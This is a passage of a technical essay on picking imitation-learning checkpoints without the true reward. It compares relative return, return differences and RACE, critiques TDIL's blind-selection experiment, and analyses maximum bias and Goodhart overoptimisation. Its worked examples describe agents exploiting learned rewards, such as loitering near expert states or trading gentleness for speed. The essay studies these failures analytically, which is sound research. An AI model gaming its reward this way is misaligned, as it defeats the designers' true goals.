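| 50 / 50 (exact match) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The ratio ranks the 90/10 agent above the 60/40 agent and is undefined for a perfect copy of the expert. The difference ranks all three correctly. With this reward, the size of the difference is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between agent and expert, one in each direction, so it is zero only for an exact match.

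### Ratio or difference

For positive totals, the choice between ratio and difference depends on the kind of error. Suppose an accurate reward would give the agent 60 points at an early checkpoint and 90 at a late one, against 100 for the expert. The late discriminator is accurate, but the early one may not be:

| Checkpoint | Error | Agent's total | Expert's total | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
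| Late | None | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | −10 |
| Early | None | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | −40 |
| Early | All rewards multiplied by 0.2 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | −8 |
| Early | 500 points added to both totals | 560 | 600 | 0.93 | −40 |

When the error multiplies all rewards by 0.2, choosing by the ratio still leads to the late checkpoint, which is correct, but choosing by the difference leads to the early one. When the error adds 500 points to both totals, only the difference leads to the right choice.

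TDIL's reward can plausibly have the additive kind of error. As in the earlier example, an average false output of 0.01 across 1,000 expert states adds about 10 points to each step, whether the agent or the expert takes it. Over 1,000 steps, an agent whose return should be 300 gets about 10,300 and an expert whose return should be 1,000 gets about 11,000, a ratio of 0.936. If the false output later falls to 0.002 and the agent improves to 800, the totals are about 2,800 and 3,000, a ratio of 0.933. The relative return has dropped slightly even though the agent has improved a great deal. The agent's return minus the expert's rises from −700 to −200.

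In the training curves from Chiang and colleagues, relative return followed the true return on their five robots, which suggests that false outputs weren't this damaging there. They didn't plot the difference, so it is unclear whether it would have followed the true return more closely than relative return did.

A constant error per step does not cancel in the difference between the agent's and the expert's returns when their episodes differ in length. If the discriminator wrongly adds 10 points per step, and the agent's episode ends in a fall after 200 steps while the expert completes all 1,000, the error adds 2,000 points to the agent's return and 10,000 to the expert's. This lowers the difference by 8,000, regardless of how well the agent behaved before it fell.

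The scale and level of a learned reward can both drift. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when episodes don't end, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes which behaviour is optimal. If episodes can end early, adding a constant to every step's reward changes how much return the agent gains by surviving. A good measure for choosing checkpoints should be unaffected by both changes, but the ratio is unaffected only by the scaling and the difference only by the constant.

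One possible remedy is to keep a fixed recording of a poor policy and score it along with the demonstration:

score = (agent's total − poor policy's total) / (expert's total − poor policy's total)

If the poor policy's true return in the example is 10 points, the early checkpoint scores 0.56 with either error and the late one scores 0.89. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which introduced GAIL, reports results on a similar scale, with a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1, but it uses the true reward. Chiang and colleagues don't test such a scale for blind selection. The constant cancels on this scale only if the recordings are equally long, which is a problem on walking tasks because a poor policy soon falls over.

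### Errors that the expert doesn't share

Neither the ratio nor the difference removes an error in states that only the agent visits. Suppose the early agent should score 60 points but often crouches in a way the expert never does, and the discriminator wrongly adds 40 points for this. Its total is 100, the same as the expert's, so its ratio is 1.00 and its difference is 0. Both measures therefore rank it above the late checkpoint. A recording of a poor policy wouldn't help either, unless that policy crouched in the same way.

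In TDIL, such errors are most likely early in training. The discriminator learns from the agent's own moves, which at first are mostly far from the expert's path. Because the agent's and the expert's states are then in different regions, there is little reason for the discriminator's errors on them to be proportional. For example, an early discriminator might give low outputs for the expert's moves because it has not been trained on similar ones. If this reduces the expert's total from 1,000 to 50, a poor agent with a total of 45 gets a relative return of 0.90.

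As the agent behaves more like the expert, more of both totals comes from the same states, so the errors should have more in common. The cancellation argument is therefore most believable for late checkpoints that behave much like the expert. Users usually most need to compare these checkpoints, but an early checkpoint could still have the highest ratio of the whole run.

### Loitering with a perfect discriminator

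Even a discriminator with no errors can give a bad policy a high relative return. Suppose there are five states in a row, and each action moves the agent one state left or right. The expert starts in the first state and walks to the fifth, which is the goal. TDIL's reward for arriving in a state is the number of expert states reachable in one more step, which is 2 for each middle state and 1 for each end state.

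| Policy | States reached | Rewards | Total | Relative return | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 7 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Shuttling agent | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 8 | 1.14 | No |

The shuttling agent scores higher than the expert without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting the totals also puts the agent ahead, since 8 − 7 = 1. The discriminator correctly identifies which moves are possible, so there is no error to cancel. The agent gets reward for being near the expert's states, whether or not it makes progress along them. If episodes end only at the goal or after 100 steps, an agent that shuttles for all 100 steps collects 200 points, for a relative return of about 29.

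TDIL's training examples include reversed moves labelled as impossible, but these don't stop the agent from shuttling in the chain. Reversed moves are possible there, and they also appear in the agent's data labelled as possible. Chiang and colleagues give positive examples a weight of 0.99, so the positive label far outweighs the negative one, and the discriminator's output stays close to 1 in both directions. The reversed examples help more where moves can't be undone. In a chain that allowed only rightward moves, the agent couldn't shuttle at all.

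TDIL doesn't train on the proximity reward alone. It also uses a cloning term and a GAIL term, and both would discourage shuttling during training, because in the third state the expert moves right while the shuttling agent moves left. On Ant, giving GAIL's reward a weight of 10% raised the average true return from 3,995 to 6,358. These terms make a loitering checkpoint less likely, but the ratio leaves them out, so it won't expose one if a run produces it. Adding the GAIL reward to both totals might help, although it would also bring in the errors of a second discriminator.

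Loitering isn't unique to TDIL. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* considers an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for other actions. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate between a wrong action and a correct one for as long as possible. This loop earns more than finishing the task if the discount factor is above about 0.618. Researchers usually train with factors close to 1, and relative return doesn't discount at all.

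The paper's remedy is to make the reward for a wrong action negative. Each wrong action then takes away what the following correct action earns, so looping can't beat finishing. The paper recommends the mixed formula, log D − log(1 − D), for this. With this formula, subtraction is the better way to compare the agent with the expert, because the expert's average approaches zero as the agent improves, which makes the ratio unusable.

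### A guarantee for GAIL's reward

Relative return has firmer support with GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), if the discriminator is fully trained and each total is divided by the number of steps. The agent's mean reward is then at most log 2, the ceiling derived earlier. The expert's mean reward is at least log 2, which takes three steps to show:

1. With D = e / (e + a), the value of 1 − D is a / (e + a). The expert's average of this is the sum of e × a / (e + a).
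2. Because (e − a)² can't be negative, e × a / (e + a) is never more than (e + a) / 4. The expert's shares add up to 1 and so do the agent's, so the sum is at most 2/4, or 1/2.
3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log(1 − D) is at least −log of the average of 1 − D, which is at least −log(1/2) = log 2.

Therefore

(agent's mean reward) / (expert's mean reward) ≤ log 2 / log 2 = 1

The ratio equals 1 only when the agent's behaviour matches the expert's exactly. This argument is consistent with Ho and Ermon's result that training against a fully trained discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between agent and expert, though Chiang and colleagues don't make the argument themselves.

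The ratio also separates good policies better than the raw return does. In the example with two behaviours, the first three rows use a discriminator fully trained on the agent's current policy, while the last two use an outdated one:

| Agent's time on A / B | Policy the discriminator last trained on | Agent's mean reward | Expert's mean reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 0.577 | 1.117 | 0.52 |
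| 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.97 |
| 50 / 50 (exact match) | 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 40 / 60 | 90 / 10 | 1.252 | 1.117 | 1.12 |
| 0 / 100 | 90 / 10 | 1.792 | 1.117 | 1.60 |

The raw mean differs by less than 1% between the 60/40 agent and the perfect copy, while the ratio differs by about 3%. The larger difference in the ratio should make the better policy somewhat easier to pick out from noisy episodes.

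When the discriminator lags, dividing by the expert's reward removes much of the distortion but not enough. The 40/60 agent's raw mean is 81% higher than the perfect copy's, and its ratio is still 12% higher. The outdated discriminator gives too much reward for behaviour B, and this agent does B more often than the expert, so the error raises the agent's total more than the expert's. With this reward, a per-step ratio above 1 can't mean that the agent is better than the expert, so it is a useful warning that the discriminator is out of date, poorly trained or affected by noise.

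The guarantee also fails for ratios of totals when episodes differ in length. In Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state task, the looping agent's total is 2.48 and the expert's is 1.79 under the same discriminator. The ratio of totals is 1.39, which ranks the looping agent above the expert, but the per-step ratio is 0.69.

None of this applies to TDIL's reward, for which Chiang and colleagues proposed the ratio. TDIL's discriminator doesn't learn to tell the agent from the expert, so training it fully doesn't raise the expert's score above the agent's. In the five-state chain, the shuttling agent's ratio is 1.14 both in total and per step, because its episode and the expert's both last four steps.

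### Comparing the agent and the expert under many rewards

Another way to deal with an unreliable learned reward is to ask how far the agent could fall behind the expert under any of a large class of rewards. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a rule for when to stop training. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. Nobody knows the weights, but the demonstrations show how much of each feature the expert collects on average. The procedure is:

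1. Find the weights, up to a fixed overall size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if the margin is no more than a chosen tolerance, ε.
3. Otherwise, train a new policy on the reward with those weights, add it to the list and repeat.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the learned reward as a classifier that separates the expert from all the earlier policies. The learned reward needn't be the one the expert cares about.

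Suppose the expert in the warehouse robot example scores 0.8 for speed and 0.8 for gentleness, one saved policy scores 0.9 and 0.2, and another scores 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.71 on each feature, the expert gets 1.13 and both policies get 0.78, so the margin is 0.35. If the tolerance is 0.1, training continues with a reward that values both features equally. Adding the same constant to both returns wouldn't change the margin, because it is the difference between them. Limiting the size of the weights fixes its scale.

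When the procedure stops, at least one saved policy comes within ε of the expert under the true weights, whatever they are, but the guarantee doesn't identify which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies by hand and pick an acceptable one, which takes at most k + 1 tests with k features. The sceptics recommend something similar, a shortlist followed by true evaluation.

They also offer a method that needs no human judgement. The agent picks one of the saved policies at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring its average features as close as possible to the expert's. The mixture performs within ε of the expert on average, but the robot could be fast and rough in some episodes and slow and gentle in others.

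The guarantee can require a very large number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many are enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

Here γ is the discount factor and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, and a tolerance of 10% of the highest possible return, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem provides no useful guarantee for a single demonstration.

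Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extend the idea to much more general classes of rewards. They treat imitation as a game in which a discriminator picks the reward that most favours the expert over the agent, and the agent tries to make even that advantage small. If the discriminator can't find an advantage of more than ε per step, then

expert's true return − agent's true return ≤ 2 × T × ε

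where T is the number of steps and every true reward lies between −1 and 1. (The 2 comes from the way they scale the discriminator's rewards.) With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, the agent is at most 20 points worse than the expert, on a scale that runs from −1,000 to 1,000.

They also show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In their example, the agent makes a fatal mistake on the first step with probability ε and then incurs a loss on every later step, so its expected loss grows in proportion to ε × T. For methods that compare actions only in the expert's states, the bound grows with T² instead, because the comparison doesn't cover what happens after a mistake.

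A high relative return doesn't give the same protection. The shuttling agent beats the expert by one point under TDIL's reward, but a discriminator that could choose any reward would choose one that rewards reaching the fifth state, which would give the expert one point and the agent none. Relative return compares the two under a single learned reward, while the bound requires the agent to do well under every possible reward, including the true one.

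Both guarantees therefore need the true reward to lie in the class considered. If the features record only speed, a robot can match the expert's speed perfectly and still hit the shelves. Ho and Ermon make this criticism of apprenticeship learning with hand-picked features. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features cannot describe the true reward exactly, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that description.

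Making the class larger reduces this risk but increases the need for data. If the class contains every possible reward, the agent must do everything exactly as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon point out that a limited set of demonstrations leaves out most of what the expert might do in a large environment, so exact matching would prevent the agent from ever doing those things. No choice of class is enough if the reward depends on something the recordings leave out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) explains that the learner can't solve the game directly when it doesn't see the context on which the rewards depend, because it can't calculate the rewards.

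### Why demonstrations don't identify the true reward

Demonstrations don't reveal the true reward, so a user can't calculate each checkpoint's true return from them. Amin and Singh distinguish several reasons for this. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Changing a reward's scale or level leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The most serious problem for choosing a checkpoint is that two rewards can value different things and still make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the expert was recorded.

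The five-state chain gives an example. Suppose one possible reward pays 1 point for finishing in the fifth state and nothing otherwise, while another pays the number of the final state. The expert's walk to the fifth state is optimal under both, but they disagree about two imperfect checkpoints:

| Policy | Points if only the goal counts | Points if the final position counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 5 |
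| Always stops in the fourth state | 0 | 4 |
| Reaches the fifth state half the time, otherwise stays in the first | 0.5 | 3 |

The checkpoint that stops early earns 0 or 0.80 of the expert's score, depending on the reward, and the erratic one earns 0.50 or 0.60. The two rewards rank the checkpoints in opposite orders. These totals contain no estimation errors, so cancelling errors cannot determine which checkpoint is better.

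Amin and Singh solve this by watching the expert in more environments. For example, the learner could offer the expert a choice between finishing in the fourth state for certain and a coin toss between the fifth and the first. An expert who cares only about the goal takes the coin toss, while one who cares about position takes the fourth state. Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can design the environments freely and the expert acts optimally in each, a small number of environments is enough to identify any non-constant reward, up to scale and an added constant.

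A user with only one recording of a rare operation can't arrange this. They could still ask the surgeon which of two imperfect outcomes is worse, and the answer may help them choose a checkpoint more than a more accurate discriminator would.

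## Does following the true return mean picking a good checkpoint?

The main evidence for relative return is a set of training curves on which it follows the true return. Choosing a checkpoint depends on something narrower, because the one checkpoint with the highest score has to be good. Suppose a run saves six checkpoints and a substitute scores them:

| Checkpoint | True return | Substitute's score |
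|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 50 | 3 |
| 4 | 70 | 4 |
| 5 | 90 | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | 6 |

Rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks and n is the number of checkpoints, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The first three checkpoints have the same rank in both orders, and the ranks of the others differ by one, one and two places. The sum of d² is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. But a user who keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint gets a true return of 60 instead of 90, a selection loss of 33%.

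If the run had also saved six earlier checkpoints, all worse than these and ranked in the right order, the correlation would rise to 0.98 but the loss would still be 33%. Most pairs in the correlation are easy to rank, such as a nearly untrained policy and a trained one, but choosing a checkpoint depends on a few hard comparisons among the best ones.

A substitute can also correlate poorly with the true return and still pick the best checkpoint. If it ranked checkpoint 5 first and the other five in the reverse of their true order, its correlation would be −0.14 and its selection loss would be zero.

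### Both measures on the same checkpoints

Kim and colleagues report correlation and selection loss side by side for their 80 cloned robot policies, with 12 checkpoints per run and 200 simulated test episodes per checkpoint. Their own score, RACE, doesn't run the policy. It works through recordings of successful episodes:

1. At each recorded state, measure how far the policy's action is from the recorded one.
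2. Divide this by a threshold based on how much the recorded actions differ in similar states.
3. Give the step a score of 1 if the result is at most 1. Beyond that the score falls exponentially, so a deviation of twice the threshold scores 0.37.
4. Multiply the scores up to each step, then average these running products over the recording.

Multiplication makes early mistakes count for more, since a robot that has gone wrong may never reach the later recorded states. In a ten-step recording with one deviation of twice the threshold, the policy scores 0.43 if the deviation comes in the second step and 0.87 if it comes in the ninth. With several groups of motors, RACE scores each group separately and gives more weight to the lowest score.

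Here are the results with held-out demonstrations. Selection loss is the share of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Indicator | Rank correlation | Picks the best checkpoint | Average selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% of runs | 8% (4–14%) |
| Distance from the expert's usual range of actions | 0.60 | 25% | 15% (5–29%) |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 24% (3–50%) |
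| Action error | −0.22 | 0% | 50% (33–66%) |

RACE's average correlation is the same as in the six-checkpoint example, where the loss on this scale would be 30/80, or 38%. RACE lost only 8%, so a correlation of 0.83 reveals little about the loss by itself. Validation loss found the best checkpoint more often than the distance measure did, but it lost more on average because its misses were worse. (The intervals overlap a lot, so neither difference is certain.)

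Anyone who plans to test a shortlist also needs to know how often it includes the best checkpoint. For RACE, the top five of the 12 checkpoints included the best one in 95% of runs.

Easy comparisons can also inflate correlations on real robots. When Kim and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy on a robot arm, the distance measure correlated moderately with success, mainly because it separated the early checkpoints from the rest. It barely distinguished between the later ones.

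RACE's results depend partly on tuning. With settings tuned for each simulated task, its average loss over three kinds of recordings was 9%, but with one shared set of settings it was 13.5%. Tuning for each task would be hard for a user who can't measure success.

### TDIL's blind-selection experiment

Chiang and colleagues also tested selection directly. They trained TDIL and four other methods from a single demonstration, picked a checkpoint from each run without using the true return, and compared that checkpoint's true return with the highest one measured during the run. One of the other methods, CFIL, is adversarial and uses a pair of density models to estimate the KL divergence between agent and expert.

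The indicator was the highest relative return for TDIL, the smallest Wasserstein distance for PWIL, and the lowest policy loss for CFIL and behavioural cloning. For f-IRL, the text also gives policy loss, but the caption of the accompanying plots gives a reverse KL loss.

| Average selection loss | TDIL | CFIL | PWIL | f-IRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2% | 7% | 17% | 27% | 75% |
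| Hopper | 4% | 4% | 31% | 32% | 27% |
| Ant | 3% | 3% | 13% | 18% | 73% |
| Humanoid | 4% | 3% | 18% | – | 18% |
| Walker2D | 3% | 50% | 45% | 92% | 45% |

f-IRL has no result on Humanoid because it performed so badly there. PWIL and cloning have identical figures on that task, including the spread between runs, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

For each of the four baselines, Chiang and colleagues reported the better of the last checkpoint and the blindly selected one. A real user couldn't make this choice, because it requires the true return. This favours the baselines, so their indicators may have performed worse than the table shows.

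Blind selection can also change how methods rank, so oracle scores can be a poor guide to choosing one. On Walker2D, oracle selection puts f-IRL second to TDIL with an average return of 4,746, ahead of PWIL at 3,391 and CFIL at 2,402. Applying each method's average loss from blind selection leaves f-IRL with roughly 400, PWIL with 1,900 and CFIL with 1,200, so f-IRL drops from second to fourth.

The results are encouraging for using TDIL on similar tasks. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, no TDIL run can have lost more than about 15%. But there were only 25 runs, five on each robot. Even if none of 25 comparable runs led to a bad choice, the true rate of bad choices could still be as high as 11%.

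### What the comparison can establish

The experiment is much weaker evidence that relative return is a better indicator than the others, because each indicator was used only on its own method's checkpoints. Suppose a stable method's late checkpoints have true returns of 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100, while an unstable method's have 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. An indicator that picks the worst of the stable method's checkpoints loses only 4% of the best return, while a clearly better indicator that picks the unstable method's second-best checkpoint loses 20%.

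Chiang and colleagues describe TDIL's training as consistently stable, so keeping the last checkpoint, or a random one from late in the run, might also have lost very little return. They mark the last checkpoint's return in their plots but don't report how much return that choice loses on average.

The CFIL results suggest the same thing. CFIL lost only 3–4% on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, about the same as TDIL, but lost 50% on Walker2D. It seems more likely that almost any late checkpoint would have been good enough on the first three robots than that policy loss is an excellent guide on those three and a terrible one on Walker2D.

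The percentages also don't show how many points were lost. Cloning lost 75% on HalfCheetah, but its oracle return was only 211, so it lost about 160 points. TDIL lost 2% of 15,666, or about 310 points. Both losses are small compared with the expert's return of 15,251. Cloning's main problem is that none of its checkpoints could make the cheetah run.

Most importantly, the table doesn't include TDIL checkpoints chosen by raw return, which are needed to test whether dividing by the expert's total helps. Raw return fell late in training on three of the robots, so it would probably have picked earlier checkpoints there. Those checkpoints would have lost little true return if the policy had already levelled off by then, but if it was still improving, the division may have prevented a large loss.

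### The bias from taking a maximum

Some of TDIL's remaining loss may not be real, because the oracle mark is partly luck. Suppose a run has 20 equally good checkpoints with a true return of 4,000, and each test has a standard error of 80 points. With normally distributed errors, the highest of 20 measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors too high:

4,000 + 1.87 × 80 ≈ 4,150

A blind choice averages 4,000, so compared with the best measurement of 4,150 it appears to lose 150 points, or 3.6%, even though no checkpoint is actually better. With 100 checkpoints, the best measurement would be about 200 points too high. TDIL's reported losses are of this size, so they could be mostly noise, depending on how precise the tests were.

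The same bias raises published scores when researchers report the best checkpoint. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) give the example of CURL, an algorithm whose reported result was the highest of ten evaluations during training. The published scores for another algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues found that this explained much of its apparent improvement over an older algorithm.

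Taking the maximum can also change the ranking of methods. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for a simulated humanoid robot doing household tasks, with 100 episodes for each checkpoint. With that many episodes, if 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, the best one will appear to succeed nearly 79% of the time on average. The paper compared several methods, with three training runs each, on a task where the robot moves a plate between racks. ACT, an imitation method, scored highest when each run's best checkpoint was averaged across runs, but Diffusion Policy had the highest average over the last five checkpoints. The paper's main results use the last-five average.

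Blind selection has the same problem because a substitute's scores are also noisy. If 20 checkpoints all have a long-run relative return of 0.90 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.99 on average. A user might conclude that the chosen policy is practically as good as the expert.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured score also favours erratic checkpoints. Suppose ten steady checkpoints have an expected score of 90 with a standard error of 1, while ten erratic ones have an expected score of 85 with a standard error of 10. The highest steady score will average about 92 and the highest erratic score about 100, so the user will usually pick a worse policy.

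### Reducing the bias

Averaging the indicator over neighbouring checkpoints helps if they are similar. In the example with a true return of 4,000, averaging over five neighbours reduces the standard error from 80 to 36 points and the average bias from 150 to less than 65. The user would then keep the checkpoint in the middle of the best group. But if policies change sharply from one update to the next, as in the experiments by Jabs and colleagues, the middle checkpoint may be much worse than its neighbours. Averaging also can't correct an indicator that is systematically wrong. In tests by Boborzi and colleagues, learned reward was an unreliable guide to OPOLO's checkpoints even after averaging.

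Another option is to judge each checkpoint by its worst episode, as Fujimoto and colleagues do. Suppose one policy always earns 4,000, while another earns 4,500 in 90% of episodes and 500 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 4,100, but over ten episodes its minimum falls below 4,000 about 65% of the time. This method also reduces testing, because a checkpoint can be rejected as soon as one episode falls below the current best checkpoint's minimum. It makes sense only if consistency matters more than a slightly higher average.

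Running the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes gives an unbiased score but doesn't improve the choice. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) follows this principle with language-model agents that work in a computer terminal. It selects a checkpoint on validation tasks, then tests it on separate benchmarks, with five attempts per task and three repeats of the whole evaluation. Selecting a checkpoint this way can hide late deterioration, because a method that collapses can still be judged by an earlier checkpoint, so the training curves need a separate check.

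Testing more checkpoints also takes more computation. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that the last policy, or the best of those tested at intervals, can be considerably worse than the best policy reached during training. They recommend using separate validation episodes to choose a policy within a fixed computing budget. Their result also means that even when the selection loss among saved checkpoints is small, the loss from not having saved a better policy could be larger.

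### The same results under three selection rules

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an idea of how much the checkpoint selection rule can change reported scores. It trains language models on mathematics and programming problems by reinforcement learning, branching some attempted solutions into alternatives to find which steps matter. The experiments compare four rules for where to branch, two old and two new, on three models and two subjects, for 24 combinations.

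The main results use the checkpoint with the highest average benchmark score for each combination. The same evaluations serve to choose the checkpoint and to report its score, so the bias from taking a maximum applies. An appendix recalculates the results in two other ways, by taking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark and by stopping every method in a comparison after the same number of steps. The average differences work out as follows:

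| Selection rule | Average score compared with a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of training steps | 0 |
| Checkpoint with the best average score | about +1.3 points |
| Best checkpoint for each benchmark | about +1.8 points |

This gain isn't necessarily all luck, because some policies may really have become worse after their peak. Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark raised the older rules' scores by 1.98 points and the new rules' by 1.71, so this choice doesn't explain why the new rules did better overall.

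Whether the checkpoint selection rule matters depends on the size of the lead. On mathematics, a new branching rule has the highest average for all three models, whichever way the checkpoint is chosen. For OLMo-3-7B, the two new rules score 23.3 and 22.2 in the main results, but both score 21.2 after a fixed number of steps. On programming with Qwen3-4B, a new rule leads by 32.2 to 31.8 in the main results, but an older one leads after a fixed number of steps. A 0.4-point lead means little when the choice of checkpoint alone can move scores by more than a point.

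### The missing test

A proper test of relative return would apply every indicator to the same pool of checkpoints. The experimenters would train TDIL and several other adversarial methods, saving the discriminator with each policy. They would then pick a checkpoint from every run using each indicator in turn: relative return, raw return, the difference between the agent's and the expert's totals, Wasserstein distance and policy loss. They should also include the last checkpoint and a random late one for comparison, because an indicator isn't useful if its picks are no better than these.

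The scores and the true returns should come from different episodes. If an agent happens to start in an easy position, both its relative return and its true return may rise, which makes the indicator look better than it is. Chiang and colleagues plot the two returns from the same training episodes, which may have strengthened the agreement between their curves.

The pool should also include runs that collapse late. In *AIPO* (2026), which trains language models to reason, the performance of every method was essentially flat after 100 to 120 of the 200 training steps. Runs like these would tell experimenters almost nothing about which indicator is better, since any late checkpoint is about as good as another. Experimenters could produce collapses by setting the learning rate too high or training the discriminator too little. They should fix each indicator's settings beforehand, so that nobody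 tunes them using the true return.

The results should include the average selection loss, with an interval, and the worst loss. Episodes from the same run are not independent evidence about an indicator, so the interval has to reflect variation between runs and tasks. Kim and colleagues calculate their interval by repeatedly drawing tasks at random, then drawing training runs within each task. Their study already has a shared pool and several indicators, but it doesn't include relative return.

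About 80 runs, the number they used, would be reasonable. Suppose two indicators differ by 3 percentage points in average loss, and the difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting it 80% of the time takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 3² ≈ 87 runs

With 25 runs, as in the TDIL experiment, the difference would have to be nearly 6 points.

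## Does the substitute survive being optimised?

Suppose a learned reward scores 999 out of every 1,000 policies correctly but gives a very high score to the last one, which exploits a flaw in the reward. A set of 20 unrelated policies has only about a 2% chance of including an exploiting policy, so the learned reward will usually look excellent to someone choosing among them. But training makes a huge number of small changes to a policy and keeps those that raise the score, so it will tend to find the exploiting policy if such changes lead towards it.

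This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Exam marks, for instance, are a worse measure of what students know once they train for the exam. In reinforcement learning the result is overoptimisation, where further training raises the learned reward while the true return falls.

Checkpoints from one run are related because the same training produced them all by increasing the learned reward. Selecting by raw or relative return therefore relies on a quantity that training has already been increasing. Action error has the same weakness for cloned policies, since cloning minimises it.

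### Why the true return can turn down

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain overoptimisation geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The frequencies that the environment allows form a shape with flat sides and corners.

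Each reward function points in the direction in this space in which its return rises fastest. The angle between the learned and true rewards measures how much they disagree, after removing any part of either reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

The warehouse robot gives a simplified version with two dimensions. Suppose a policy earns points for speed and for gentleness, and the two can't add up to more than 10. The rewards are

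learned reward = 2 × speed + gentleness

true reward = speed + 2 × gentleness

The angle between them is about 37°. Training that always takes the steepest route up the learned reward goes through these stages:

| Stage | Speed | Gentleness | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reaches the limit of 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| End of training | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

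At first the robot gains both speed and gentleness, with two points of speed for every point of gentleness, and the true reward rises too. Once it reaches the limit, it can raise the learned reward only by giving up gentleness for speed, which raises the learned reward by 4 points and lowers the true reward by 4. Relative return would also choose the last checkpoint here, because the learned reward is frozen.

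The true return doesn't have to fall after training reaches a limit. If the true reward were 3 × speed + 2 × gentleness, the angle would be only 7°, and the true reward would rise from 26 at the limit to 30 at the end. In larger problems, training reaches one limit after another and changes direction each time. A fall becomes more likely as training goes on, and is less likely if the angle is small.

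Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew a true reward at random and made learned rewards by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so a user can't infer from it how likely a discriminator trained on demonstrations is to fail. The experiments do show that overoptimisation can happen without anyone designing a reward to be exploitable.

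### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. If θ is the largest angle there could be between the two rewards, training should stop before the first step where

(rise in learned return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the learned reward)

The distance is measured in the space of action frequencies. In the robot example, the length of the learned reward is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. Up to the limit, the learned reward rises by 10 points over a distance of 4.47, or 2.24 per unit. After that it rises by 4 points over a distance of 5.66, or 0.71 per unit. With θ = 37° the threshold is 1.34, so training stops at the limit and keeps the true reward of 14.

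The rule is designed for the worst case, so it stops training as soon as the true return could fall under any reward within the angle θ, even if it would rise under most of them. If the true reward were 3 × speed + 2 × gentleness and the user still allowed for 37°, training would stop at 26 points instead of 30, a loss of 13%. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. About four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, so much of this reward was probably lost unnecessarily. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding overoptimisation is essential.

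The main objection is that the user has to know θ. If the user of the warehouse robot believed θ was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.58 and training would continue to the end, losing the 4 points. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

They suggest estimating the angle from how the reward was learned and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. A user who can get such judgements could instead use them to compare a shortlist of checkpoints. Estimating the angle from the data is risky because the angle depends on all states, including those missing from the data. A learned reward may match the true one throughout the demonstrations but be badly wrong elsewhere, and training can lead the policy to the states where it is wrong.

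The geometry also assumes that the learned reward stays fixed. A reward that is updated during training can sometimes correct itself. For example, GAIL's discriminator trains on the agent's recent behaviour and can learn to distinguish an exploit from expert behaviour. TDIL's discriminator learns only which moves are possible, so more training wouldn't stop it from rewarding an agent that lingers near the expert's states.

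### Frozen rewards in language models

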